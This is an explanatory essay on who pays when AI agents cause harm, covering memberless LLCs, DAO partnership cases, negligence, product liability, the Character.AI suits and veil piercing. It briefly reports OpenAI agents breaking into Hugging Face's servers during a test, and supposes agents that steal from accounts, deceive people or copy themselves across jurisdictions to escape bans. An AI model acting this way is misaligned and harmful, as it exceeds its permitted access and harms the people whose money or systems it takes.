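Other countries give founders less freedom. Bayern, Burri and colleagues compared US law with the law of three European countries, and in each they found a way for software to run a company, though the structure usually included a human.

German lawyers have argued since 1915 about whether a GmbH, the German equivalent of an LLC, can continue after losing its last member. The prevailing opinion is that it can continue only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of the main objections was that a company without members has nobody to make its decisions. Software that could make those decisions would weaken that objection, but German law still requires the company's directors to be human.

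Swiss law is stricter about ownership. A company may not hold all its own shares, even through a subsidiary, which rules out Bayern's pair. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* responds to Bayern from a Swiss perspective, and the joint study summarizes its conclusions. The most promising Swiss form is the foundation, which has no members by definition and may run a business. It must have a purpose that benefits someone, a board of human trustees (the government requires at least three) and permanent supervision by a public authority.

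An ordinary Swiss company may let software make its management decisions as long as it has a human board. A director who properly delegates to human managers is liable only for failing to choose, instruct or supervise them with care. Swiss courts might refuse that protection to a director who delegated to software, and hold the director liable for the software's decisions as if the director had made them. The example company's victims could then sue the director, but how much they collected would depend on the director's savings, or on whether a shareholder had promised to cover the director's losses.

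A British company needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership does not. It needs two members, both of which can be companies, and they can agree to adopt the software's acts as the partnership's own. If only one member remains and lets the business continue for more than six months, that member becomes personally liable. Two members who leave at the same time seem to escape this rule. The partnership would then be fragile, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up and nobody would be left to sign its accounts. Bayern, Burri and colleagues knew of no litigation over any of these arrangements.

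### Why LoPucki thinks such companies would be dangerous

Bayern saw few drawbacks in letting software run a company alone. Any program can already own property and make contracts if one willing person sets up a company and does whatever the program suggests, so he thought removing that person would change little. LoPucki replies that the person matters a great deal. Almost anyone would refuse to do some things, however profitable. A government can also threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and relatives can apply pressure. Neither the threat nor the pressure would work on software, so LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to prosper first in crime.

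Algorithmic entities are also easy to copy. LoPucki reports that a founder could register a company in some places for as little as $70, and that Delaware would do it within an hour for $1,000. If an entity had copied itself into ten jurisdictions, and each had a 90 percent chance of banning such entities, on average one copy would survive. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 65 percent.

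Copying the software would also make the judgment-proof problem worse. The software behind the example company could split the $5 million among 20 companies with $250,000 each, all running the same agent. If one of them caused the $100 million harm, its victims could claim only against that company's $250,000, or a quarter of a cent for each dollar they lost. A human owner can also split a business this way, as taxi firms have done with their cabs. But LoPucki notes that when one person controls all the companies, a court has a basis for ignoring the separation between them. Courts have not settled whether copies of a program count as one controller.

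LoPucki goes too far in claiming that nobody can deter an algorithmic entity. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect AIs that run a company with human owners to respond rationally to the threat of liability, because they need the company's money and computing power to reach their goals. The same reasoning would apply to a memberless company. As in Shavell's model, the company's assets would limit the deterrence, because a company with $5 million can't lose more than that.

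Gervais and Nay take a more hopeful view in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (Science, 2023). They treat the memberless LLC as a real possibility that would bring actors no human directs into the legal system. They would rather give AI a legal form than try to ban powerful systems, because a company gives claimants and regulators a definite target. They also want developers to train AI agents to follow the law, and to build other AI systems that check whether they do. A company is easier to sue than a program running on unknown servers, but the proposal relies on the agents obeying the law. If one of them doesn't, its victims can again recover only from the company's own assets.

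### Why one permissive state may be enough

A company can register in one US state and do business in all the others. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where it registered, its home state, governs its structure wherever it operates, including the relations between the company, its owners and its managers. Otherwise a company active in 50 states might have to obey 50 conflicting sets of rules for electing its directors. Bayern relies on this doctrine to argue that other states would have to accept a memberless LLC that was valid in its home state.

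Suppose the example company registers in Virginia and its agent empties bank accounts in California. A California court would normally apply California law to decide whether the victims have a claim and how much they lost, and Virginia law to decide whether the company validly exists without members. Courts often also use the home state's law to decide whether an owner must pay the company's debts. LoPucki objects that lawyers call these matters internal even though they affect outsiders. The home state also decides who may form a company and what they must disclose about themselves, and people the company injures in other states cannot vote there.

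States earn money from registering companies. LoPucki found that company fees and taxes made up 27 percent of Delaware's budget in 2004. A state that adds restrictions risks losing this income to a state that doesn't, so he expects competition between states to lead to almost no regulation. Bayern had written that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked his technique. LoPucki answers that founders would then register somewhere else.

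The owners of a company called Centros formed it in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement, which was meant to ensure that companies had some money. They did all their business in Denmark, and Denmark refused to register a branch of the company. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that Denmark could not refuse, so Centros could operate there without meeting the requirement.

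LoPucki acknowledges that any government can seize assets on its own territory, and that a US state may set conditions for outside companies that want to do business there, as long as it does not interfere with interstate commerce. He thinks governments rarely use these powers, but the politics could change after a large enough accident. Delaware, the leading seller of registrations, has also not behaved quite as he predicted, because its 2026 draft law would bar its new AI-run companies from operating without an owner.

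### Finding the people behind the company

A claimant who wants to sue a founder first has to find out who the founder is. LoPucki cites a study in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. American firms were the least likely to ask for a notarized document.

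LoPucki doubted that Congress would act, and quoted an estimate that a bill to make companies name their real owners had a 1 percent chance of passing. But Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. From 2024, most small companies had to tell the US Treasury which human beings exercised substantial control over them or owned at least 25 percent. New companies also had to name the person who filed their formation papers.

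In March 2025 the Treasury withdrew most of these requirements through an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business there must still report, and they do not have to name their American owners. A memberless LLC formed in Delaware or Virginia therefore does not have to name anyone to the Treasury.

The original requirements would have been of limited help to victims. The register was open to law enforcement and, in some cases, to banks, but an injured person could not search it. A memberless LLC that filed truthfully would also have had no owner to report. The most useful entry would have been the name of the person who filed the papers, because that person might be the founder or know who the founder was.

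Banks may now be the better source, because a separate federal rule has required them since 2018 to identify a human who controls or manages a company when it opens an account. A claimant who sues the company could ask a court to order its bank to hand over that person's name. But the person might have only lent their name for a small fee, and a company that deals only in cryptocurrency may have no bank at all.

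### When no valid company exists

Many groups that run software together never file the papers to form an LLC, and US law can then treat them as a general partnership. A partnership arises when two or more people carry on a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they meant to form one. Each partner is personally liable for all of the partnership's debts, though creditors usually have to exhaust its own assets first. If the example business were an unregistered partnership, a partner with $200 million could owe the whole $95 million that the business could not pay.

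Courts have considered this rule in cases about decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that runs a project through blockchain software. Its participants hold tokens that let them vote on changes to the software, and often on how to spend a common fund. bZeroX ran a platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In 2021 it handed control to a DAO, later known as Ooki DAO. According to the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, bZeroX's founders believed that this would put the business beyond the reach of the law.

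The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for offering illegal trades. The DAO had no office or officer to receive the lawsuit, so the agency delivered the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, a federal court in California accepted this and held that a DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. Nobody appeared in the DAO's defense. In June 2023 the court imposed a $643,542 penalty on the DAO and ordered its website shut down. It did not order individual token holders to pay. The two founders had already settled with the CFTC, which treated them as personally liable for the DAO's violations because they had voted with their tokens.

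*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* came closer to making participants pay from their own money. A thief tricked one of the platform's developers with a phishing email and took about $55 million in cryptocurrency. Users who lost about $1.7 million sued for negligence. In March 2023, another federal court in California ruled that the users had plausibly alleged that the holders of voting tokens were in a general partnership, and it let the claim proceed against the founders and two investment firms.

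Lido is a DAO that lets people earn returns on their cryptocurrency. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an investor who had lost money on its tokens sued for securities violations. In November 2024, at the opening stage of the case, a third California judge rejected the argument that Lido was mere software that nobody could sue. The judge also let the claim continue against three large investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because the complaint alleged that they had taken part in running Lido. The judge dismissed the claim against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged too little about its role.

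In *Sarcuni* and *Samuels*, the courts decided only that the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, could amount to a partnership. The rulings are still a warning to people who share the profits and control of an AI agent without registering a company. They matter less to a founder who works alone, because one person cannot form a partnership and software that is not a legal person cannot be the second partner. A lone founder without a company owns the business and is personally liable for its debts. A founder who has truly given up both control and profit is harder to describe as an owner, and the victims' claim would depend on what the founder did before leaving.

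Since 2021, Wyoming has let DAOs avoid partnership liability by registering as a kind of LLC, which smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) can help manage. The smart contracts must be updatable, so a DAO cannot make its software impossible to change. Wyoming's ordinary LLC law governs whatever the DAO statute doesn't cover, including companies with no members. The statute gives software a role in management but doesn't settle whether a company can operate without members, the arrangement Bayern would like.

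A second Wyoming law, in force since July 2024, lets at least 100 people who share a nonprofit purpose form a decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association. The association may run a business as long as the proceeds serve that purpose, and its members have limited liability.

Neither law requires the organization to hold a minimum amount of money or to carry insurance. If the partners in the unregistered business had formed a Wyoming LLC before the accident, the partner with $200 million would not owe the remaining $95 million just for being a partner. The victims could claim the $5 million in the common fund, but to recover more they would have to prove that someone was personally at fault.

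## Suing developers, deployers and parent companies for their own conduct

Suing the people who were personally at fault is usually simpler than attacking the company's structure. Limited liability does not protect people from liability for their own wrongs, whether the company is an ordinary LLC, a memberless one or one of a pair that own each other. Victims do not have to persuade a judge to disregard the company, and they can still claim its $5 million. But to recover the rest, they must prove fault by someone who can pay it.

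### Negligence in building, releasing or supervising an agent

A claimant suing for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. A developer might breach this duty by testing an agent too little, releasing it with a known fault, or ignoring later reports of problems. A deployer might breach it by letting the agent send payments of any size without a person's approval.

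US courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. A court using that test could find the example company careless for skipping the $400,000 precaution, which would have cut expected harm by $1 million a year. The developer of the company's AI model might be able to take the same precaution at the same price. If it skipped the precaution and had enough money to pay the whole $100 million, it would face expected damages of $2 million a year, so it would choose to take the precaution. A claim against the developer can therefore restore some of the incentive that the company's lack of money removes.

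The main difficulty is proving that a company was careless. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will hold AI makers strictly liable if judges see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to show what was wrong with a company's testing, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has not yet settled on good practice. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host. OpenAI had warned users about such errors and worked to reduce them, and the court would not hold it liable merely for releasing a system that makes mistakes.

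Courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself. Anat Lior of Drexel University gives Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where it's clear that something went wrong without examining the software. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes adding this kind of inference to negligence law as a "malfunction doctrine". If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help the example company's victims, but the jury would still have to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user had been careless.

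Liability also depends on the kind of harm, because US courts generally don't let strangers sue in negligence for purely financial loss. If the example company's agent shut down a hospital's equipment, injured patients could sue, but if it emptied bank accounts, a court might find that the developer owed the account holders no duty of care. There are exceptions, and in *Sarcuni* the negligence claim over stolen cryptocurrency survived its first challenge. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

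Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for AI liability but sees a serious drawback. A developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that it knew about the danger, so the threat of lawsuits discourages the research that everyone else relies on. Ramakrishnan therefore also wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work in advance.

In *Whodunit?*, Stephen Pearson proposes protecting end users from negligence claims and holding them liable only for reckless or intentional misuse. He has in mind people like an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes a scandal that an AI made up. The case for protection is much weaker for someone who gives an agent access to other people's money. If the protection covered that person too, victims of ordinary carelessness would have a claim only against the developer.

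### Defective products and their components

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the maker's behavior, and bystanders as well as buyers can sue. A US manufacturer is strictly liable if a product leaves the factory different from its intended design. For design flaws, many courts now ask whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost, which is close to a negligence test. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball traces this change to an influential 1998 restatement of the law.

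Under the usual US rule, the supplier of a component can also be liable, but only if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model might therefore avoid liability, while one that helps a start-up build the model into a medical adviser might not.

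In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury in 2025 divided the fault for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot software. It put 67 percent on the driver, who had looked away from the road to find his phone, and 33 percent on Tesla. Tesla did not have to cover the driver's share, so it owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

Product liability law developed around physical goods and has long been difficult to apply to software. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release and a developer's internal use of its own model among the situations it may not cover. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during an internal test, not through a product OpenAI had sold, so Hugging Face would have a stronger claim for negligence or unlawful access to its computers than for product liability.

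The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer that integrated it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against an importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

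The directive also accounts for developers changing software after they sell it. A manufacturer normally has a defense if the defect appeared only after the sale. It loses that defense if the defect came from an update it controlled, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so it would do little for someone if an AI agent stole their savings. It also cannot make an insolvent company pay. Member states may set up compensation schemes for when the liable companies are insolvent, but the directive does not require them to.

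In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bringing fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, once a victim proved fault, presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over stolen money or discrimination therefore still depend mainly on the national laws of the 27 member states.

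### When the "agent" is software

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This is the most common form of vicarious liability, and it would help victims if a court treated an AI agent as an employee. But under US law, only people and legal entities can be legal agents. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) explains that the law regards a computer program as an instrument through which somebody acts.

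Companies have trouble avoiding liability by blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the chatbot on the airline's website. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to compensate the passenger.

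California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies the same idea to lawsuits over AI generally. A defendant that developed, modified or used the AI may not argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not impose strict liability. The victim still has to prove a case against the defendant, which can argue that it was careful, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

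Treating software as an employee would not solve the judgment-proof problem. The employer would most naturally be the company that runs the agent, which would face more liability but have no more money to pay it. A court would also need a standard for deciding whether software had behaved negligently.

Agency law is more useful when the agent is a company. If the example company acts on behalf of a richer business and under its control, the richer business may be liable for the company's wrongs. Owning the company's shares does not by itself create this relationship. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software, which many employers used, had discriminated against him. A federal court in California let him sue Workday directly, on the theory that the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, making the company, not its software, their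 agent. Petrin cautions that the ruling depended on anti-discrimination statutes and may not extend to other kinds of harm.

### Handing an agent to the wrong person

Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, a person who lends a car to a driver they know to be drunk can be liable for the crash. The claimant has to prove that the defendant supplied something to a person despite knowing, or having reason to know, that the person was likely to use it dangerously. A developer that keeps serving a customer after learning that the customer runs scams is in a similar position. But the doctrine traditionally covers physical objects and physical harm, so a court would have to extend it to software used to steal money. Liability also depends on what the supplier knew about a particular recipient, and a developer with millions of customers will know little about most of them.

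A rich firm might instead hire the example company to do its risky work. Firms are not usually liable for the negligence of independent contractors, though they can be liable for carelessly choosing an incompetent one. It is doubtful whether a lack of money alone makes a contractor incompetent. In *Becker v. Interstate Properties* (1977), a US appeals court predicted that New Jersey courts would hold a property developer liable for hiring a contractor without enough money or insurance. A New Jersey appeals court refused to follow it in *Cassano v. Aschoff* (1988). Few courts have accepted the *Becker* rule, which would stop firms from avoiding liability by hiring companies that could not pay.

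### Managers and founders

A manager who personally commits a wrong, or directs someone else to commit it, is liable together with the company. The victims must show what that manager knew and did, which is difficult when many people contributed to the decision. In a memberless LLC, the founder may be the only person they can sue, and only over choices made before the founder left.

Directors also owe duties of care and loyalty to their company. Victims normally can't enforce these duties themselves, but if the company goes bankrupt, whoever administers the bankruptcy may sue the directors and share the proceeds among creditors. Petrin points out that Delaware and Canadian statutes protect directors who rely in good faith on certain human experts, but not those who rely on AI tools. A director who approved a dangerous product because an AI system had assessed it as safe would need another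 defense.

Personal liability gives managers a strong reason to be careful, but most managers couldn't pay anything close to $95 million. The insurance that companies buy for directors and officers also often excludes claims for bodily injury. A parent company may have more money.

### When a parent company is liable for what it did itself

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the government wanted a parent company to help pay to clean up a Michigan chemical plant that its subsidiary had owned. The Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable merely because it controls its subsidiary in the way owners normally do. But a parent that operated the plant itself is liable as an operator, without any need to pierce the veil. To count as an operator, the parent must have managed or directed work connected with the pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about complying with environmental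 rules.

In *Bestfoods*, the Court presumed that people who hold posts in both a parent and its subsidiary act for the subsidiary when they make its decisions. But one manager worked only for the parent and had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks, so the Court sent the case back for a closer look at what this manager had done. Akey and Appel found that pollution rose after the decision, which suggests that the Court's distinction between owning a subsidiary and operating its plant left some subsidiaries with less reason to be careful.

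*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, while *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019) concerned ordinary negligence. About 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the local company that ran a copper mine and its London parent, Vedanta, alleging that the mine had poisoned their water. The UK Supreme Court let the claim against Vedanta continue. It held that a parent may owe its own duty of care to people its subsidiary harms, depending on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the relevant operations. A parent that tells the public it supervises its subsidiaries may owe the duty even if it does not. The Court decided only that the villagers had an arguable case, and Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

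### A developer that can switch the model off

A developer that sells access to its model usually owns no part of the company using it, but it may control more of the dangerous activity than many parent companies do. When the model runs on the developer's servers, every decision the example company's agent makes passes through them. The developer can quickly change the model, watch for misuse and close the company's account.

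In *Bestfoods*, the Court asked what the parent actually did, so the power to intervene would not be enough. Liability under *Vedanta* likewise depends on how far a parent used its opportunity to supervise. A claimant would therefore have a weak case under either decision against a developer that provides the same service to everyone and never looks at how customers use it. The case is stronger if the developer designed the agent's safeguards, monitored its activity and decided which warnings to act on. Published promises to detect and stop misuse would also help a claimant relying on the reasoning in *Vedanta*. No court is known to have applied either decision to an AI developer in this way.

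Victims have the strongest case when the developer knew about the harm while it was happening. Suppose a bank tells the developer on Monday that the agent is emptying accounts, and the developer could cut off the company's access within an hour but waits until Thursday. If the agent took $30 million before the report and $70 million during the delay, the developer could be liable for close to $70 million for failing to act. To recover the first $30 million, the victims would need to prove an earlier fault, such as poor testing.

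A rule based on supervision may lead developers to watch their customers less, because watching them creates a duty to protect strangers. Ramakrishnan similarly fears that liability will discourage research into risks. Courts could reduce the incentive to watch less by also asking whether a reasonable developer would have monitored the agent, so that a developer would not benefit from failing to monitor it.

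### Character.AI, its founders and Google

The lawsuits over Character.AI, an app that let people talk to invented characters, are the clearest example so far of claimants suing others as well as a small AI company. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded the app's developer, Character Technologies, in 2021. In 2024 they returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Weeks later, Megan Garcia sued the company, both founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with the app's chatbots.

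Garcia argued that Character Technologies' founders had developed the underlying technology at Google, and that Google had supplied a component of the app and knowingly assisted the company. She did not need to argue that Google owned Character Technologies. Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had never designed or managed the app.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. She accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also allowed the claims against Google, which rested on allegations that it had made a component and aided the company's wrongs. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and she let Garcia gather evidence on that point. The judge had to assume at this stage that Garcia's allegations were true,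 although Petrin describes the ruling as a finding that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk.

In January 2026 Garcia and several other families told the courts they had agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google. The terms are confidential, so the public doesn't know how much Google paid, if anything. No court decided whether a supplier like Google is liable for a chatbot built on its technology. But the families showed that such a claim can survive its first serious challenge, which gives a rich defendant a reason to negotiate.

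Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed possible litigation costs and the high cost of running the service among the causes. As of August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

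The company then auctioned its assets. It reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that one buyer had bid over $32 million for the app and that Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a license to the company's technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the bid for the app at $24.7 million. A judge is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8. At its August rate, the company would lose more than $20 million between the bankruptcy filing and December 31, when the sales are due to be completed. The costs of running a bankrupt business are generally paid before injured people's claims.

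Other families are still suing the company, and they may find it hard to collect from whoever buys the app. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, which would leave claimants with a share of the proceeds. Forty states and the District of Columbia objected to the rules for the sale. Rijo (2026) reports in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* that the judge intended to reject the objections, but that the company dropped a clause treating a creditor's silence as consent to the sale.

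Bankruptcy automatically halts most lawsuits against the bankrupt company but not normally those against other defendants, so a family with a good claim against Google can usually continue it. Google also can't use a Character Technologies bankruptcy to cancel that claim without the family's consent, because the Supreme Court ruled out such forced releases in its 2024 *Purdue Pharma* decision.

### Bills before Congress

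Members of Congress have proposed both wider liability and new protection for developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents that hack civilly and criminally liable. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The draft is meant to help people who, like the example company's victims, have no contract with anyone involved.

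Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would instead protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, as long as the developers published certain information about how the systems work. An injured patient would then depend on the doctor's insurance for compensation.

Other drafts would limit what states can do. A Senate proposal would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A House draft would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A developer sued in California might argue that such a law displaced AB 316, and whether that argument succeeded would depend on the law's final wording.

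None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass by the start of January will lapse with the current session. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new bills on testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

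### Harm that these claims miss

A negligence claim fails when everyone involved took reasonable care and the agent still did something nobody could have foreseen. A claim that requires knowledge or intent, such as fraud, may also fail if the agent deceived people without any human knowing. US courts have sometimes combined what several employees knew and treated it as the company's knowledge, but that doesn't help the claimant if no employee knew anything relevant. Petrin thinks such gaps in liability are rare, because investigators can usually trace harm to a failure in design, testing or supervision.

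He may be right, but victims need a defendant who is both at fault and able to pay. Suppose the developer tested its model well and told customers to cap payments, and the example company ignored the instruction. The company is plainly to blame but cannot pay in full. To recover more than the company's $5 million, the victims would have to hold the owner liable without proving that the owner was personally at fault, which normally means piercing the corporate veil.

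Contracts can also shift losses onto people who did nothing wrong. Ball writes that software companies have long sold products "as-is" and disclaimed liability in their terms of service. In the earlier example, an error in a legal-services product cost 20,000 customers $5,000 each. If the terms limited each claim to $100, the provider would owe $2 million instead of $100 million. Some courts refuse to enforce such limits, especially after gross negligence or physical injury, and the EU's new directive forbids them for claims it covers.

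These terms do not bind strangers. Ball wants AI systems to negotiate contracts that divide the risk of each use and provide money for injured bystanders, in return for protecting developers from tort claims. A reader replied that this avoids the main question of who should bear the loss when a careless developer injures someone it has no contract with. The reader has the better argument, because the bystanders would not take part in those negotiations. The developer can make its customer promise to reimburse it for such claims, but a promise from the example company is worth at most $5 million.

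Models with published weights are the hardest case. The publisher can't monitor a downloaded copy or switch it off, so most arguments based on control no longer apply. A victim could still claim that it was careless to publish the weights at all. The publisher can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards, but a court weighing reasonable care may count the many useful things other people do with the model in the publisher's favor.

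The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the resulting defects, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. AB 316 applies to people who modify AI as well as to those who develop it. These rules make the person who altered the model a proper defendant, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or acting through a company with no assets.

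## When a court will make the owner pay

If a court pierced the corporate veil and made the owner pay, the example company's victims could recover the $95 million that the company cannot pay, because its owner has another $200 million. But judges, who created this remedy, have never settled its limits. Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, found that lawyers litigate it more than any other question in corporate law. He quotes scholars who despaired of explaining the results, including Easterbrook and Fischel, who wrote that piercing happens "freakishly".

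### What victims must prove

To make an owner pay a company's debt, most US courts require proof that the two were so closely joined that the company had no real separate existence, and that protecting the owner would lead to fraud or injustice. An unpaid judgment alone is not enough of an injustice, because everyone who asks a court to pierce the veil has an unpaid claim.

Victims usually rely on evidence that the owner mixed personal and company money, or siphoned off the company's earnings so that little remained for creditors. They may also point to evidence that the company ignored formalities such as meetings and records, or that the owner gave it far too little money for the risks it took.

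States weigh this evidence differently. In New York, victims must show that the owner completely dominated the company and abused its corporate form to commit a wrong or injustice. A ruling quoted in the New York Appellate Digest lists ignored formalities, inadequate capital, mixed assets and personal use of company funds as relevant factors. California courts ask whether an "inequitable result" would follow if only the company had to pay, and they give more weight to inadequate capital than New York courts do.

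Delaware is stricter. A federal court there held in *Mobil Oil v. Linear Films* (1989) that piercing requires "fraud or something like it" (quoted in Macey and Mitts, *Finding Order in the Morass*, 2014), and that the fraud cannot be the wrong the plaintiff is suing over. If the example company's agent stole from bank accounts, the theft would not count as that fraud. The victims would have to show that the owner had used the company itself to cheat them, for instance by taking out its assets so that it could not pay a judgment.

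An owner who fears New York or California law can register the company in Delaware. Thompson doubts that this always works, because the internal affairs doctrine, which applies the law of the state where a company is registered, was meant for disputes between shareholders and managers. Even a court that applies Delaware law has a lot of discretion, so victims may still gain by suing in a state whose judges pierce the corporate veil more readily.

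English courts pierce the corporate veil only in rare cases. *Prest v. Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a divorce in which the husband's companies held the disputed properties. Lord Sumption said that a court may pierce the veil when someone deliberately uses a company they control to evade or frustrate a legal obligation they already have, according to the New Law Journal. The husband had not done this. His wife still won because the companies held seven properties on trust for him, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013) explains. Courts may also look behind a company to find out who is really involved, but Counsel's *Stripping away the veil of deceit* notes that Lord Sumption did not regard this as piercing.

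Someone who sets up the example company before its agent has hurt anyone is not evading an existing obligation, so the victims' claim against the owner would fail on Lord Sumption's test, however little money the company had. They might succeed if the owner already owed damages and moved the business into a new company to avoid paying. The wife's case did not depend on this test, and Lord Clarke pointed out that counsel had not argued the distinction between evasion and concealment. Even so, the victims would probably do better in England by suing a parent company for its own negligence, as the Zambian villagers did in *Vedanta*.

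### Taxis in New York and a swimming pool in California

In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the New York Court of Appeals considered a structure much like one that an AI company's owner might use. William Carlton held shares in ten taxi corporations. Each had two taxis, and each taxi carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. A taxi belonging to one of the corporations, Seon Cab Corporation, severely injured John Walkovszky. He claimed that the ten corporations operated as a single business and that Carlton had split it up to defraud people the taxis might injure.

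The court dismissed the claim against Carlton. It held that a company's inability to pay for an injury is not a reason to make its shareholders pay. Otherwise, thousands of drivers who each owned one taxi through a corporation would also be personally liable. The court said that if the required $10,000 of insurance was too little, the legislature should raise the requirement. Walkovszky had alleged that the corporations had too little capital and mixed their assets, but he gave no details showing that Carlton was running the business as his own and moving personal money in and out of it.

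Judge Keating dissented. In his view, the owners had deliberately kept the corporations short of money and continually drained their income, knowing that a fleet on the streets 24 hours a day was bound to injure people. He thought the legislature had set the minimum insurance requirement for people who could afford no more, and had not meant to protect a profitable fleet that could have bought better coverage.

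Walkovszky rewrote his complaint to allege that Carlton and the other shareholders were running the fleet in their individual capacities. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), the New York Appellate Division let the new complaint proceed, although the fleet and its insurance were the same as before. A claimant suing an AI company's owner in New York therefore needs evidence of how the owner handled money, and may have to find it before getting access to the company's accounts.

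The California Supreme Court, in *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), was more willing to consider a company's capital. A girl had drowned in a public swimming pool that Seminole Hot Springs Corporation leased and ran. Her parents won a $10,000 judgment against the company, which had no substantial assets. They then sued Cavaney, the company's lawyer, who was also a director and its secretary and treasurer. He said he had taken these posts temporarily as a favor to a client.

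The court held that owners are personally liable if they "provide inadequate capitalization and actively participate in the conduct of corporate affairs". Seminole had very little capital compared with the risks of its business. The court inferred that Cavaney had helped run Seminole because the company had kept its records in his office for a time. It also rejected the idea that a director could disown the responsibilities of the post. The parents still lost their judgment against his estate, because Cavaney had not controlled Seminole's defense in the first lawsuit. His estate was therefore entitled to relitigate Seminole's negligence and the amount of damages. The example company's victims could avoid this problem by suing the owner and the company together.

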